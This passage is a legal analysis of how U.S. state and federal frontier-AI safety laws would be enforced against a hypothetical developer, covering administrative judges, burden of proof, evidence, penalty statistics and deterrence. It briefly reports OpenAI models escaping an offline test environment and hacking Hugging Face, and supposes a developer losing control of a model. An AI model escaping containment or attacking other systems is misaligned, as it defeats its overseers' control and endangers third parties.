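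The outer layer of protection has gone, at least for now, but the statute that protects the judges themselves remains. In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether that statute is valid. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not expressly address "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, and that the ruling may affect administrative law judges. Losing the outer layer arguably weakens the Justice Department's 2025 objection to multiple layers, but a court could read *Slaughter* more broadly and strike down the remaining layer too.

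In March 2026, before *Slaughter*, the Merit Systems Protection Board took a broad view of the president's power. It held that two assistant chief immigration judges had no statutory protection from removal because they were inferior officers with significant power to decide cases and make policy. The same reasoning could cover administrative law judges, although immigration judges are not among them. Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* reports more than 1,000 administrative law judges and about 10,000 other officials who decide cases.

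The two immigration judges appealed to the Federal Circuit, which reviews the board's decisions. The Association of Administrative Law Judges (2026) filed a brief supporting them in July. Another brief, described in the Office of Sen. Van Hollen's *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief*, argues that *Slaughter* concerned top officials and does not control a case about inferior officers. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026) reported in August that the court would consider the case in the fall.

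Winning this argument could hurt a company facing a penalty. If the protection fell, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department brought the charges, could fire a judge for ruling in Larkfield's favor. National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* raises the same worry about whistleblower cases, where the officials deciding them must be able to rule against the administration without fear of losing their jobs.

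Section 557 offers some protection against political pressure by barring interested people outside the agency from privately discussing the merits with the officials who will decide the case. A federal appeals court applied this ban to the president and White House staff in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993). *Slaughter* treats agency decisions as part of the president's own power, so the White House may now argue that the 1993 ruling was wrong.

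### Objecting before the hearing ends

A company usually has to finish the agency's process before it can go to court. *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) created an exception for objections to the agency's structure. Axon had sued to stop an FTC hearing over its purchase of a competitor, arguing that the administrative law judge had too much protection from removal and that the commission should not be both prosecutor and judge. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Axon was right, but it held that a district court could hear those claims immediately, because a later appeal could not undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding.

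Under *Axon*, Larkfield could therefore go to court early to argue that its judge was not validly appointed or that the judge's job protection was unconstitutional. It would have to wait for the final order before arguing in court that the earlier version of its model was close enough or that the judge had wrongly admitted a document.

Suing early doesn't guarantee that the hearing will stop. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld orders halting labor-board cases against SpaceX and other companies that had challenged removal protections. But in 2024 the Tenth Circuit refused a similar request from Leachco, a maker of infant products, because the company had not shown irreparable harm. A company that waits until the hearing is over may get little from a removal claim, since under *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it generally has to show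 that the protection affected the outcome. By contrast, the usual remedy for a faulty appointment under *Lucia* is a new hearing.

### What the SEC's success rates show

The SEC win rates that Gorsuch cited in *Jarkesy*, 90 percent in-house and 69 percent in court, match a count that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2015. It covered defendants in contested cases from October 2010 to March 2015. The newspaper also found that the commissioners, who had approved the charges, had ruled for the agency on appeal against 53 of 56 defendants since January 2010.

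The SEC's choice of where to bring each case could produce the whole 21-point gap without any bias. For example, the SEC might win 95 percent of easy cases and 60 percent of hard ones in either forum. If six in seven of its in-house cases were easy and only one in four of its court cases were, it would win 90 percent in-house and 69 percent in court. Those proportions are invented, but the SEC does bring some cases in-house that it is almost certain to win, such as those to bar a broker whom a court has already convicted of fraud. Settlements distort the comparison further because they remove different cases in each forum.

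Urska Velikonja, a law professor, tried to account for such differences in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (2017). Her study included cases from before and after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which let the SEC seek penalties in-house from many more defendants. It found no robust correlation between the forum and the outcome. This is better evidence than the raw percentages, but there are so few contested cases that the study could have missed a modest bias.

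A former SEC judge told the *Journal* that the chief judge had criticized her for ruling too often for defendants. The SEC's inspector general investigated and reported no evidence of improper influence. Since *Jarkesy*, the SEC has had to take its fraud penalty cases to court, which leaves few new in-house cases to compare, so the success rates are unlikely to settle the argument.

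## What the agency must prove

To fine Larkfield, the Commerce Department would have to show that each count is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Larkfield would not have to prove that it complied, and if the evidence were evenly balanced, the department would lose. A court of appeals would later apply a looser test, asking only whether a reasonable mind could have accepted the department's findings.

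Because the hearing is formal, section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act sets the burden and standard of proof. Suppose also that Congress copied its definitions of the violations from New York's RAISE Act.

### Who has to persuade the judge

Section 556(d), in the National Archives text, puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order". In a penalty case, the proponent is the department, because it is seeking the order.

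Lawyers long used "burden of proof" in two senses. A party meets a burden of production by presenting enough evidence to require a response. A burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the term means the burden of persuasion in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Labor Department had been awarding benefits to workers whenever the evidence for and against a claim was equally strong. The Court ruled six to three that this "true doubt" rule violated the Act, because the claimant was asking for the order and so had to lose when the evidence was evenly balanced. The dissenters cited committee reports from 1945 and 1946 that described the burden as one of coming forward with evidence.

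In a penalty case the same rule helps the company. If the administrative law judge thought it equally likely that Larkfield's earlier test did and did not satisfy the framework, Count 1 would fail. The department also could not adopt a rule that resolved every doubt about a safety test against the developer. Congress could, because another statute can override section 556(d). It might, for example, tell judges to presume that a developer with no record of a test never ran it. Congress had already enacted presumptions that made the miners' claims easier to prove.

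### How strong the proof must be

Section 556(d) also requires a sanction to rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". The Supreme Court interpreted this requirement in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The SEC had found that a mutual-fund manager committed fraud and permanently barred him from working with investment advisers. He argued that such a harsh sanction, based on circumstantial evidence of his intent, required "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between a preponderance and the criminal standard of beyond a reasonable doubt. The Court held 7–2 that a preponderance was enough, relying partly on a House report that described agencies' duty to weigh conflicting evidence and follow the preponderance.

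The phrase "substantial evidence" is confusing because it also appears in the Act's provision on judicial review, where it means something weaker. Suppose the judge in Larkfield's case thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the company's public statement was false. A reviewing court might uphold a finding of falsity, because a reasonable mind might accept the evidence for it. But the judge cannot make that finding, because she thinks the statement was probably true. An agency that applied the reviewing court's test to its own findings could punish companies it believed were innocent.

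Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting in *Steadman*, objected that courts had traditionally required clear and convincing proof of fraud, and that a lifelong ban from a profession was harsher than many criminal penalties. His argument would help Larkfield most on Count 2, which accuses it of misleading the public. But the Supreme Court has kept to the lower standard, applying it to investors' fraud suits in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983).

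In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), an overtime-pay case, the Supreme Court unanimously said that preponderance of the evidence is the default standard of proof in civil litigation. A higher standard applies only if a statute or the Constitution requires it, or if the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as revoking citizenship. An ordinary fine fits none of these exceptions, and the Court cited a 1914 civil-penalty suit in which a preponderance was enough. Moving Larkfield's case from the agency to a federal court would therefore change who decides it, but probably not how much proof the government needs.

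The fund manager in *Steadman* made no constitutional argument, so a company could still claim that due process requires stronger proof. That claim would probably fail, because the Court has accepted it only in cases involving much greater losses, such as confinement in a mental hospital or the end of a parent's rights.

Congress can set a higher standard of proof, as it has for some whistleblower claims. A statute can also split the burden of proof between the parties. In whistleblower suits under California's SB 53, once an employee shows a violation by a preponderance of the evidence, the company must prove it had legitimate reasons for its conduct, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

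### The elements of each count

To win on any of the three counts, the department must prove that Larkfield is a large frontier developer. The New York State Legislature's text counts the computing used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so the department might need training records as well as the company's accounts.

For Count 1, failure to follow its own framework, the department must also prove that:

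- the framework promised a biological-weapons test before release;
- the promise covered this model;
- Larkfield released the model without doing what it had promised.

The department does not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt. Larkfield's defense, that its test of an earlier version was close enough, depends on how its framework is worded. The RAISE Act requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. If Larkfield wrote that any further training on biology was a substantial change, the department could cite that definition against it. If Larkfield promised only "appropriate testing", the department would struggle to prove a breach. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague promises, although the Act requires them to describe their methods in detail.

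For Count 2, the false statement, the department must prove that:

- Larkfield made a statement about its compliance with the framework;
- the statement was false or misleading;
- the error was material, meaning roughly that it would matter to a reasonable reader.

The Act's exemption requires both good faith and reasonableness, so an engineer's honest mistake would not qualify if the release checklist showed that nobody had run the test.

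The RAISE Act leaves open who must prove the exemption. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, a 2025 pension case, the Supreme Court treated exemptions as ordinarily affirmative defenses when a statute sets them apart from its prohibitions, according to Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous US Supreme Court Sides With Cornell University Employees in ERISA Case*. A defendant must plead and prove such a defense, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cunningham v. Cornell University*. The RAISE Act puts its exemption in a separate paragraph, so the burden would probably fall on Larkfield. The company could reply that this paragraph is in the same subdivision as the ban, whereas the pension statute puts its exemptions in a different section from its prohibitions. If the judge could not decide whether the statement was reasonable, the party with the burden would lose the count.

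For Count 3, late reporting, the department must prove that:

- the event was a critical safety incident;
- by a particular time, Larkfield had either concluded that such an incident had occurred or learned enough to support a reasonable belief that it had;
- Larkfield did not report it within 72 hours of that time.

The department says Larkfield had the necessary facts on day 0. Larkfield reported on day 13, so the report was on time if the reporting period began on day 10 or later. Suppose an alarm sounded on day 0, engineers confirmed on day 4 that they had lost control of the model, and a hospital told the company on day 11 that someone had been injured. Since loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, Larkfield's report was on time unless it had signs of an injury before day 10.

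Larkfield could not delay the deadline by avoiding a formal conclusion, because the test is whether the facts it knew would support a reasonable belief. But the test covers only facts the company has learned, so a developer with poor monitoring may get a later deadline than a careful one. California's SB 53 has a similar problem. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that the law's 15-day period runs from "discovery", and Mondaq lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined.

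### "Knowingly" and "willfully"

The RAISE Act's penalty clause uses neither word, so for Count 1 the department would not have to show that anyone at Larkfield realized the company was breaking its framework. The penalty clause in S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill on advanced AI, also does not mention state of mind. It would fine a person who deploys a system without meeting the bill's requirements at least $1 million a day.

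"Knowingly" usually means that a person knew the relevant facts, whether or not they knew the law. Adding the word to Count 1 would change little, since Larkfield admits that it never tested the final model. It would matter more for Count 2, where the government would have to prove that Larkfield knew its statement was wrong, as under the FRONTIER Act.

Proving what a company knew is harder because it knows things only through its staff. Larkfield's spokesperson may have believed that the test took place while an engineer knew that it had not. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether to combine what different employees knew. The First Circuit allowed it in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash transactions. The D.C. Circuit refused in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government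 money.

The meaning of "willfully" depends on the statute. Under the Communications Act, a deliberate act is willful even if the person did not intend to break the law. In other civil statutes, the word also covers reckless disregard of a legal duty. In criminal law, it usually means the person knew the conduct was illegal. The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to willfully violate an emergency order, according to PolicyRisk, but its civil penalties would cover more conduct.

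California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a government might try to prove knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an offline test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The state sued on November 16 under its law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. Those statements help to show what happened, but they are weak evidence of what the company knew beforehand because it made them after the attack. Earlier risk assessments or staff warnings would be much stronger evidence.

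### Why hearsay is admissible

Hearsay is a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts often exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. Section 556(d) has no rule against hearsay, so the parties usually argue at the hearing about how much weight an outside tester's report deserves.

The leading case is *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales, a truck driver in San Antonio, claimed disability benefits for a back injury. His own doctor testified that he was totally disabled. The government relied on written reports from doctors who had examined him but did not testify. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that such reports could support a decision against him. It gave several reasons for trusting them:

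- The doctors were independent and had examined Perales themselves.
- They had used standard tests and described their findings in detail.
- Specialists in different fields had reached consistent conclusions.
- Perales could read the reports before the hearing and could have subpoenaed the doctors, but he did not.

Lower courts have enforced these limits. Mass Legal Services' *Browne v. Richardson* summarizes a ruling that a decision could not rest solely on a report by a doctor who had only read the medical file. The court called the report "hearsay based on hearsay." In *Josephine Gullo v. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare*, a court objected to a judge's heavy reliance on a doctor's report because the claimant had no chance to rebut it.

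*Perales* is a weaker precedent for penalties than for benefits. The Court stressed that the Social Security agency was deciding claims, not acting as an opponent, and that live medical testimony at more than 20,000 hearings a year would be very expensive. The Commerce Department, by contrast, would be prosecuting Larkfield in a single large case and could afford to bring its main witnesses to the hearing.

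### Test results, logs, audits and incident reports

A judge could weigh an AI safety report by considering the reasons for trusting the doctors in *Perales*. An evaluator who ran the model, kept the prompts and answers, and explained the scoring resembles a doctor who examined the patient. If Larkfield could also inspect that material and question the evaluator, the judge could give the report considerable weight. A report that gave only a final score would deserve much less weight.

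Illinois's SB 315 will soon produce many such documents. Its annual audits start in 2028, and the full reports will go to a state agency and the attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors would have access to unredacted records and could not make material misrepresentations in their reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But an auditor who only reads the company's paperwork is in much the same position as the doctor in *Browne*. Such an auditor's report may show that Larkfield had a testing policy without showing that anyone followed it.

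Some audit conclusions also depend on judgment. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent auditors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

Logs are better for establishing what happened and when. For Count 1, they could show whether anyone ran the promised test on the final model. For Count 3, they could show when staff opened an alert, but not whether they understood it. If a log is missing, Larkfield may never have run the test, or it may have deleted the file under a routine policy. The judge could hold the missing log against Larkfield if the company should have kept it, but the department would still have the burden of proof.

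An expert can explain these records to a judge who doesn't know the field. In *Perales*, the hearing examiner called a neutral medical adviser who explained an unfamiliar nerve test, and the Supreme Court approved. An administrative law judge might use an AI specialist in the same way, provided Larkfield could question the specialist. But explaining how a test works does not prove that the tester ran it properly.

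Larkfield's own incident report might be the department's best evidence on Count 3. The RAISE Act requires a report to give the incident's date and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. After filing one, Larkfield could hardly deny the first element, but it could still dispute when it learned the facts. The Act exempts these reports from public-records requests but does not stop the government from using them to seek a penalty. A company has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, although its employees do. As a result, lawyers will probably advise developers to write as little as the law allows, which would make the reports less useful for preventing future incidents.

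### A worked example: 12 failures in 200 trials

Suppose Larkfield also promises in its framework that its released model will give dangerous help in at most 3 percent of attempts to misuse it for biology. A government tester makes 200 attempts and gets dangerous help in 12 of them, or 6 percent.

If the true failure rate were exactly 3 percent, the tester should expect about 6 failures. Chance alone will sometimes produce more. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of failure, the probability of 12 or more is

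$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{200} \binom{200}{k}(0.03)^k(0.97)^{200-k} \approx 0.018$$

or about 2 percent. It would be even lower if the true rate were below 3 percent.

The judge needs to know the chance that the model exceeds the limit, given this result. The calculation instead assumes that the model meets the limit and gives the chance of a result this bad. The department's lawyer would be wrong to conclude from it that there is a 98 percent chance that Larkfield broke its promise, because that chance also depends on how common models that exceed the limit are.

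Suppose 950 of 1,000 models have a true failure rate of 3 percent and the other 50 have a rate of 6 percent, which exceeds the limit. The chance of failing exactly 12 of 200 trials is about 1.1 percent for a model with the lower rate and about 11.8 percent for one with the higher rate. About 10 of the compliant models and 6 of the others would therefore produce this result. Only 6 of those 16, or about 37 percent, exceed the limit, which falls short of a preponderance. If half of the 1,000 models had the higher rate, about 92 percent of the models with this result would exceed the limit.

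Those proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The judge needs other evidence about this model, such as Larkfield's internal results, earlier tests or known weaknesses in its safeguards, but does not have to choose a number.

The wording of the framework may make the statistics unnecessary. If Larkfield promised that the *measured* rate on this test would not exceed 3 percent, then 6 percent is a breach whatever the true rate is. If it promised a limit on the true rate, the judge would also need to know how the tester got the result:

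- **Was it the same model?** The tester must have used the released version with its normal safeguards.
- **What counted as a failure?** If 4 of the 12 answers turned out to be harmless, 8 failures would remain. A model at the 3 percent limit would produce 8 or more about 25 percent of the time.
- **Were the trials independent?** If the tester repeated 20 requests ten times each, two badly handled requests could account for all 12 failures.
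- **How many tests did the department run?** If it ran 40 such tests on models exactly at the limit, there would be about an even chance that at least one would show 12 or more failures.

The department could answer much of this by running a larger test. If 1,000 new, independent attempts again produced a 6 percent failure rate, the chance of a model at the limit doing at least that badly would be less than one in a million. Even if only 5 percent of models had the higher rate, the judge could then be almost certain that this model was one of them.

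## How large the penalty is and whether it deters

If the government proved its whole case, Larkfield could owe up to $2 million in California and up to $7 million in New York. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same conduct could cost $12 million or $370 million, depending on how a court counted the days. For a developer earning $20 billion a year, only the $370 million penalty is likely to exceed the profit from releasing a major model early.

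### Counting violations

The maximum penalty is the statutory cap multiplied by the number of violations. New York's main penalty clause counts violations by act, so an incident report ten days late is one violation, just like a report one day late. A court might treat the longer delay as more severe, but it could not go above the cap.

The attorney general can raise the maximum penalty by charging more than one violation for the same events. The New York State Legislature's text requires a large developer to summarize its risk assessments in a public report on each new model, and failing to publish a compliant report is itself a violation. If Larkfield's false claim about the test appeared in that report, she could charge both the false statement and the defective report, which could add $3 million to the maximum.

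The FRONTIER Act counts violations by day. That is easy to apply to a late report, which stays late until the company files it, but harder to apply to a skipped test. The government could argue that Larkfield breaks its framework every day it offers an untested model. Larkfield could reply that it promised a test before release, so it broke the promise only once, on release day. The U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

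Suppose Larkfield ran the test and corrected its claim 180 days after release, and that it had knowingly made the claim in its release report, as the federal bill requires for Count 2. If both breaches continued for the full 180 days, the penalties could total $370 million, including $10 million for the late incident report. If each breach was complete on the first day, the total would be $12 million.

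The table shows the maximum penalty for a developer earning just over $500 million a year and for one earning $20 billion, assuming both spend enough on AI to count as large under the federal bill.

| Law and breach | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act: disclosure statement a year late, $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| FRONTIER Act: disclosure statement a year late, $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | 0.73% | 0.02% |
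| SB 53: Counts 1 and 2 | $2 million | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| RAISE Act: all three counts as first violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| RAISE Act: one first violation, two subsequent | $7 million | 1.4% | 0.035% |
| FRONTIER Act: Counts 1 and 2 for one day each, Count 3 for ten | $12 million | 2.4% | 0.06% |
| FRONTIER Act: Counts 1 and 2 for 180 days each, Count 3 for ten | $370 million | 74% | 1.85% |

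A fixed fine is 40 times as heavy for the smaller company. The European Union reduces this difference by tying its maximum fines to turnover.

### Choosing an amount below the cap

The RAISE Act gives courts one factor for setting the penalty amount, the severity of the violation, and the FRONTIER Act gives none. Older federal statutes are often more detailed. The Clean Water Act, for example, requires courts to consider the seriousness of the violation, the violator's economic benefit from it, past violations, good-faith efforts to comply and the penalty's economic impact on the violator.

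Under that list, Larkfield's clean record and its test of an earlier version would help it, but its profit from the early release would count against it. A New York court looking only at severity might not consider the profit. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s general penalty policy starts with what the violator gained and adds an amount for seriousness.

Inflation slowly reduces the real value of a fixed penalty cap. Federal agencies normally raise their caps every year in line with consumer prices, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026) explains that a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price index, and that the law allows no substitute. Agencies therefore still use the 2025 amounts. The missing index could also complicate the 2027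 adjustment, because the formula compares each October's index with the previous October's.

The annual inflation adjustment covers penalties that an agency enforces in court, so it would apply to the FRONTIER Act's caps. The RAISE Act doesn't adjust its penalties for inflation. If inflation were 3 percent a year, its penalty of $1,000 a day would be worth about $744 in today's money after ten years.

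Settlements usually reduce the penalty further. Suppose New York's attorney general has a 60 percent chance of winning, and both sides expect a win to bring $3.5 million, half the $7 million cap. The expected award is $2.1 million. If a trial would cost her office $1 million and Larkfield $2 million, she does better by settling for anything above $1.1 million, and Larkfield does better by settling for anything below $4.1 million. Larkfield might pay more to avoid a public trial, and she might take less if the company also accepted an outside monitor.

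A settlement can be far below the maximum penalty, as in the Seagate export case. The Commerce Department's charges covered about $1.1 billion in sales, so a cap of twice their value would have been about $2.2 billion. Seagate settled for $300 million, payable over five years. The department described the penalty as more than twice its estimate of the company's profit from the sales.

### The deterrence condition

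The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the expected punishment. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) gives the version for polluters: a company complies if breaking the rules would save it less than the perceived chance of punishment multiplied by its size. In symbols, a penalty deters if

$$p \times F \ge G$$

where *p* is the chance that the company ends up paying, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from the breach.

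Suppose skipping the biological-weapons test lets Larkfield release its model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. The breach has a 50% chance of being discovered, and if it is, the government has a 50% chance of proving its case and collecting the penalty. Larkfield therefore has a one in four chance of paying, so the penalty must be at least $200 million for the expected penalty to match the extra earnings.

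New York's $7 million maximum would be too low even if the attorney general caught every breach. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the maximum deters only breaches worth up to $1.75 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 46 minutes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a penalty of $1 million a day on a single count would reach $200 million after 200 days, but only if the court agreed that the breach had continued for that long. Seagate paid slightly more than twice its profit, but even a penalty of twice the profit deters only a company that expects at least an even chance of paying it.

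Better detection lowers the penalty needed to deter a violation. If audits like those Illinois will require raised a violator's chance of paying from one in four to four in five, a penalty of $62.5 million would be enough. Legislators who don't want enormous fines have a good reason to fund audits and whistleblower protection.

Some economists would base the penalty on the expected harm instead of the company's gain from the violation. If skipping a safety test added a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $100 million. With a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty would be $400 million. This approach fits the purpose of a safety law better, but nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably. A company's accounts provide at least some evidence of what it gained.

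### What the formula leaves out

A developer can lose much more than the fine. Customers may leave, and skilled staff may move to a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would let a court order compliance, which could delay a release. An exporter that breaks the rules can lose its licenses. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. If a developer earning $20 billion a year had to withdraw models that bring in half its revenue for that long, it would lose about $520 million, more than any total in the table.

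The formula also leaves out other factors that weaken deterrence. The manager who skips the test may earn a bonus for a fast release and pay none of the fine. The company may also value beating a competitor far more than the extra month's profit.

Higher penalties can also encourage concealment. Under the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, a developer that learned of a critical safety incident six months ago and never reported it could owe about $180 million. Reporting it now would stop the daily penalties from growing but would also reveal the breach. A discount for companies that voluntarily report their violations would help. The Commerce Department's export guidelines offer one, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

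### Evidence from workplaces and pollution

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) describes a study he conducted with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose firms in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms the agency had not inspected. The inspected firms later had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The decline lasted at least five years, and the study found no loss of jobs or sales.

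The evidence is good, but it doesn't come from a true randomized trial. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the agency's lottery but weren't drawn, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. A U.S. Department of Labor review rates the causal evidence as moderate for that reason, although injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections.

The study also measured the effect of inspections, not fines. Levine notes that an inspector may simply have told an employer about a hazard. That information would matter less to a frontier developer, which has its own safety researchers and lawyers, than to the firms in the study, which had only 34 employees on average.

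The study used insurance claims instead of the injury logs that employers keep for inspectors, because inspections often make employers keep fuller logs. Reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after federal regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. AI regulators could see incident reports rise in the same way after a large penalty, even if developers had become more careful.

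*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied the effect of publicizing fines. From 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, generally $40,000. Fines just above and just below the cutoff were almost the same size, so comparing what happened afterward isolates the effect of the press release. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73 percent fewer violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release, but told Safety+Health (*'Regulation by Shaming'*, 2020) that the figure depended on some assumptions.

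Publicity seems to deter employers largely because they fear how workers would respond. Johnson (2022) reports that the effect was much larger where unions were strong, and also larger where local newspapers were strong. Frontier developers have few unions, but they compete for researchers who can easily leave, so publicity might deter them too. However, they already get so much press coverage that another critical story may add little.

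Environmental research offers more evidence about penalties themselves. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed studies mainly of the EPA and state regulators. They found that enforcement reduced later violations both at the targeted company and at others, and cut pollution as well as paperwork offenses. The Regulatory Review reports that higher possible fines made hazardous waste violations significantly less likely.

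*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a wider review that combined 58 studies of corporate crime, found weaker evidence of deterrence. Regulatory policy was the only strategy that significantly deterred companies on its own, and its results were inconsistent. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect. The two reviews are compatible if fines work mainly as part of a system of regular inspections. In that case, both reviews would be a poor guide to a law that relies on occasional lawsuits.

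### A few very large AI firms

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that penalizing one company influences others. There are so few frontier developers that all of them would hear about the first fine within hours and could study the complaint. But if the fine were only $1 million, they would also learn that a breach costs little.

Success can't be measured the same way for AI developers. Injuries and spills are common enough to count, but a law against catastrophic risk is meant to prevent events that may never have happened. There are also too few companies to form two groups of 409. Researchers could check whether developers ran the tests they promised, but that would not show whether the tests made anyone safer.

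*Written Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (Shimshack, 2019) describes another problem, "enforcement leakage". When one state enforced the Clean Water Act more strictly, competitors in other states produced and polluted more. Strict penalties in one country could similarly help AI developers elsewhere. New York's law limits leakage within the United States because it covers any frontier model that operates in the state, but penalties would be hard to collect from a foreign developer with no assets there.

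### Court review of an agency's choice

When an agency chooses a lawful penalty, courts seldom reduce it. The leading case is *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission Co.* (1973). The Department of Agriculture had suspended a livestock business for 20 days for misstating the weight of cattle. An appeals court struck down the suspension, partly because the department had been more lenient with others. The Supreme Court restored the suspension and held that courts may overturn a sanction only if it has no basis in law or no justification in fact. It also held that a sanction is not invalid merely because it is harsher than those in similar cases.

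Courts apply the same approach to fines. If the Commerce Department had authority over Larkfield's three counts and fined it $6 million after fining a competitor $2 million, the difference alone would not be enough to overturn the fine. Larkfield would have a stronger case if it showed that the department ignored a statutory factor or based part of the amount on a count it had failed to prove.

### The ban on excessive fines

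The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to confiscate $357,144 that a man was taking out of the country without reporting it. The money was lawful, and failing to report it was his only offense, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *From Austin to Pung*. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that taking all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offense, for which the federal sentencing guidelines would have allowed a fine of no more than $5,000.

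The Excessive Fines Clause also covers civil forfeitures that serve partly as punishment, and it has applied to the states since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). Courts have disagreed about whether it covers ordinary civil penalties. The First Circuit held in 2022 that it did not apply to a penalty for failing to report a foreign bank account. The Eleventh Circuit disagrees, and in June 2026 it told a lower court to decide whether a $2.3 million penalty of this kind was excessive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Excessiveness of CEO’s $2.3 Million Tax Penalty Must be Reviewed* (2026). *Jarkesy* should help companies argue that the clause applies, because the Supreme Court treated the SEC's civil penalties as punishment in that case.

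In August 2025 a New York appeals court threw out $464 million that the state's attorney general had won in a civil fraud suit against Donald Trump, according to Reason's *An Appeals Court Says the $464 Million Fine in Trump's Civil Fraud* (2025). The trial judge had called the money disgorgement, but the appeals court treated it as an excessive fine. Trump later asked the state's highest court to overturn the liability findings too, according to Law&Crime's *Why Trump is hoping that a Michael Cohen blog post will help*.

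*Jouppi v. Alaska* (2026), now before the U.S. Supreme Court, could change whether courts judge the seriousness of an offense in the abstract or by what the particular defendant did. Alaska wants to take a pilot's $95,000 plane because he prepared to fly a passenger's beer to a village that bans alcohol, though he knew of only a six-pack. The state's highest court allowed the forfeiture because of the harm that alcohol does in rural Alaska generally. At the argument on December 1, several justices thought it unfair to take valuable property for a minor offense, according to KNBA's *Supreme Court mulls seizure of Cessna used to transport beer* (2026). A ruling is expected by July 2027, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court to Decide Standard for Analyzing Excessive Fines Clause Challenge* (2026).

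Whether a fine looks excessive could depend heavily on whether Larkfield's violation is judged in the abstract or on the company's own conduct. Skipping a biological-weapons test risks mass death, so almost no fine would look excessive for that kind of violation in general. But Larkfield tested a similar model, and nobody has shown that skipping the final test hurt anyone, so a large fine could look excessive for what it did.

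Focusing on the defendant's own conduct would also conflict with the deterrence condition. The $200 million penalty is four times Larkfield's gain because three out of four offenders pay nothing. Larkfield could argue that it is paying for breaches that other companies got away with.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also not settled whether the clause protects corporations. It left the question open in a 1989 footnote, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. In 2019 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the clause does protect them. The state had fined a small Denver motel $250 to $500 for each day it went without workers' compensation insurance, about $841,000 in all. But the court ruled that judges should consider whether each daily fine is excessive, not the total, according to Law Week Colorado's *Excessive Fine Protections Apply to Corporations, Supreme Court Holds*. In January 2020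 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

If federal courts followed Colorado, Larkfield could not base its challenge on the $370 million total under the FRONTIER Act. It would have to show that a $1 million penalty was grossly disproportionate to one day of offering an untested model. The Colorado court also considered ability to pay, so a developer earning $500 million a year might have some chance, but one earning $20 billion, about $55 million a day, would probably fail.

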